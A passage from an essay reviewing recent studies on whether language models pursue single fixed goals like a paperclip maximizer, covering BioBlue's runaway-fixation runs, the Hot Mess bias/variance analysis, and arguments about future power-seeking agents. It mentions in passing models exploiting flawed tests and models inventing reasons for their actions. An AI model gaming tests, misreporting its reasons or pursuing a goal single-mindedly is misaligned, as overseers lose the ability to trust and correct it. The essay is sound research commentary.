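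Agents can also keep a goal in mind and still not finish the job. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to collect a given number of distinct items, and an independent program checked the results. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often succeeded when they needed 50 items, but with 100 they succeeded only three times out of nine in each condition. They stopped before they had enough, which is the opposite of the fault Bostrom worried about, where a machine makes 32 paperclips and then recounts them for ever.

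All these goals came from instructions, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model had a final goal. An accountant can keep a client's books faithfully for forty years without caring about the client's money. Arike and colleagues similarly note that their tests don't cover goals that a model acquires in training.

### Sliding into one goal

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports the result that looks most like a paperclip maximizer. It tested two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple games that rewarded balance. Each game lasted 100 steps, and each model played it ten times. After every step, the models could see the rewards and penalties for each objective separately.

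In one game, the model had to keep two levels near a target of 100, a little like keeping a body fed and watered. Random changes pushed the levels up and down, and the model could add to either. Both models usually managed well with a single level. With two, they sometimes began sensibly but then kept adding to one. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 5 units, then 20, then 75, and by the end was adding more than 300 at a time. The level finished almost 11,000 above its target.

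Another game let the model collect up to 10 units per step, divided between A and B. Each additional unit of either was worth less than the one before. In one run, GPT-4o mini began by taking five of each. Within six steps it was taking only B, and it continued to do so until the end, although its instructions were to balance the two.

| | Total of A | Total of B | Reward for collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
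| Start | 110 | 120 | 0 |
| What the model did | 125 | 1,105 | about 236 |
| An equal division | 615 | 615 | about 337 |

The rewards in the table follow from the game's formula, which uses logarithms. The game also penalized imbalance. On the last step alone, the penalty was 489 points, more than twice what the model had earned by collecting things in the whole game.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures systematically resemble runaway optimizers. The pattern of behaviour is similar, but a machine maximizing its reward would have divided the units equally, and one whose only goal was B would have taken 10 units of B from the first step. The model became single-minded without gaining by any of the game's standards, which makes it closer to Golden Gate Claude than to a paperclip maximizer.

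Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, among other explanations, that the models imitate their own recent answers, which fits what Arike and colleagues found. They also suggest that developers may have trained the models on a simple weighted sum of different rewards. A sum like this can favour putting everything into one goal, as it did for the machine that made only staples. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It's also unclear how often the failures happen, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected examples from the logs and didn't publish overall scores.

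Larger models can be narrow in a milder way. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five models choose their own goals while learning a task. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, so knowing about many goals evidently didn't make them try many.

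### Steady errors and scattered ones

If a capable AI goes wrong, it might steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might just do things that make no sense. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more common. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose a machine should cut wire into lengths of 100 millimetres. If it cuts every piece to 104, its squared error of 16 comes entirely from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it alternates between 96 and 104, its average is exactly right and the same squared error comes entirely from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

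They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

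Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall than smaller ones. Their errors were more consistent than the smaller models' on easy questions, but tended to be more scattered on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

That prediction goes well beyond the measurements, because most of the tasks measured whether models found the right answer, not what they were trying to achieve. A paperclip maximizer could give a different wrong answer every time someone asked it a hard chemistry question, because it can be unsure how to reach its goal while the goal stays fixed. The agents that built games for hours kept their goal, though they may have made scattered mistakes in the code.

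Hägele and colleagues also caution that the targets in their tasks were well chosen. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect the steady part of the error to matter more as models improve, because a better model will pursue the wrong target more accurately. The models that exploited flawed tests are an example of how this can happen.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that a coherent model can still give varied answers, because a question may be ambiguous or the model may be indifferent. A perfect maximizer asked to choose between two identical paperclips can say "left" today and "right" tomorrow. The study therefore used an AI judge to look for answers that contradicted one another. The contradictions were most glaring in models that researchers had trained further on some narrow behaviour.

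This gives critics some encouragement, since adding a narrow tendency to a general model seems to produce a muddled one. Some of these models were confused about who they were, or invented reasons for what they did. But the researchers added the tendency after broad training, and a model trained with it from the start might show it more consistently.

### Present training and possible minds

Critics can fairly say that no language model has yet behaved like a machine with one final goal. The models' preferences are broad, their rankings don't reliably guide their work, and when they become fixated, it seems accidental. This supports Amodei's view that the picture of a single-minded AI poorly describes today's models.

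The fact that language models represent many goals is weaker evidence that every general mind must have many goals. Language models learned from what people wrote, and people want many things, so humans and language models are not independent examples of general minds with varied motives. The models may represent many goals because the human writing they learned from does, rather than because general intelligence requires it.

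Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences, and suggest that this is because the models learned from much the same text. The same problem therefore affects this finding, which might seem to favour the critics even more because we might expect it if intelligence led every mind towards the same goals. GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives also makes it hard to believe that the models were discovering moral truths.

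Defenders can reply that their arguments were only ever about future machines that can reshape the world on their own, not today's models. That is reasonable, but then they can't treat a model's occasional fixation as an early paperclip maximizer. Byrnes and *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* both predict that training on long tasks will make models pursue outcomes more ruthlessly. The experiment with the selfish game player shows that training on one task can change behaviour in others, but a model that shares less money is still far from having only one goal.

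Hägele and colleagues offer a more general reason to doubt that AIs will become maximizers. A language model is a system whose state changes step by step as it writes. Among all possible systems of this kind, those that act as optimizers of a fixed objective have "measure zero", which means that a system picked at random has zero probability of being one. But such optimizers can still exist, and developers don't pick systems at random. They use training to search for the ones they want.

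Grace considers whether AIs might turn themselves into maximizers. An agent with inconsistent preferences has some reason to fix them, since it may work against itself, but she doubts it will always succeed. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

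Companies may not want maximizers. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximizers tend to do damage whenever someone gets their goal slightly wrong, customers will have a reason to buy a less single-minded system. She accepts that there are also incentives to want maximizers, since a system that works out for itself how to reach an objective saves people a lot of thinking.

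Even if these pressures made language models fully coherent, they wouldn't necessarily narrow the models' goals. A model could rank all 500 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes without any cycles and still have goals involving parrots, paintings and the value of a human life.
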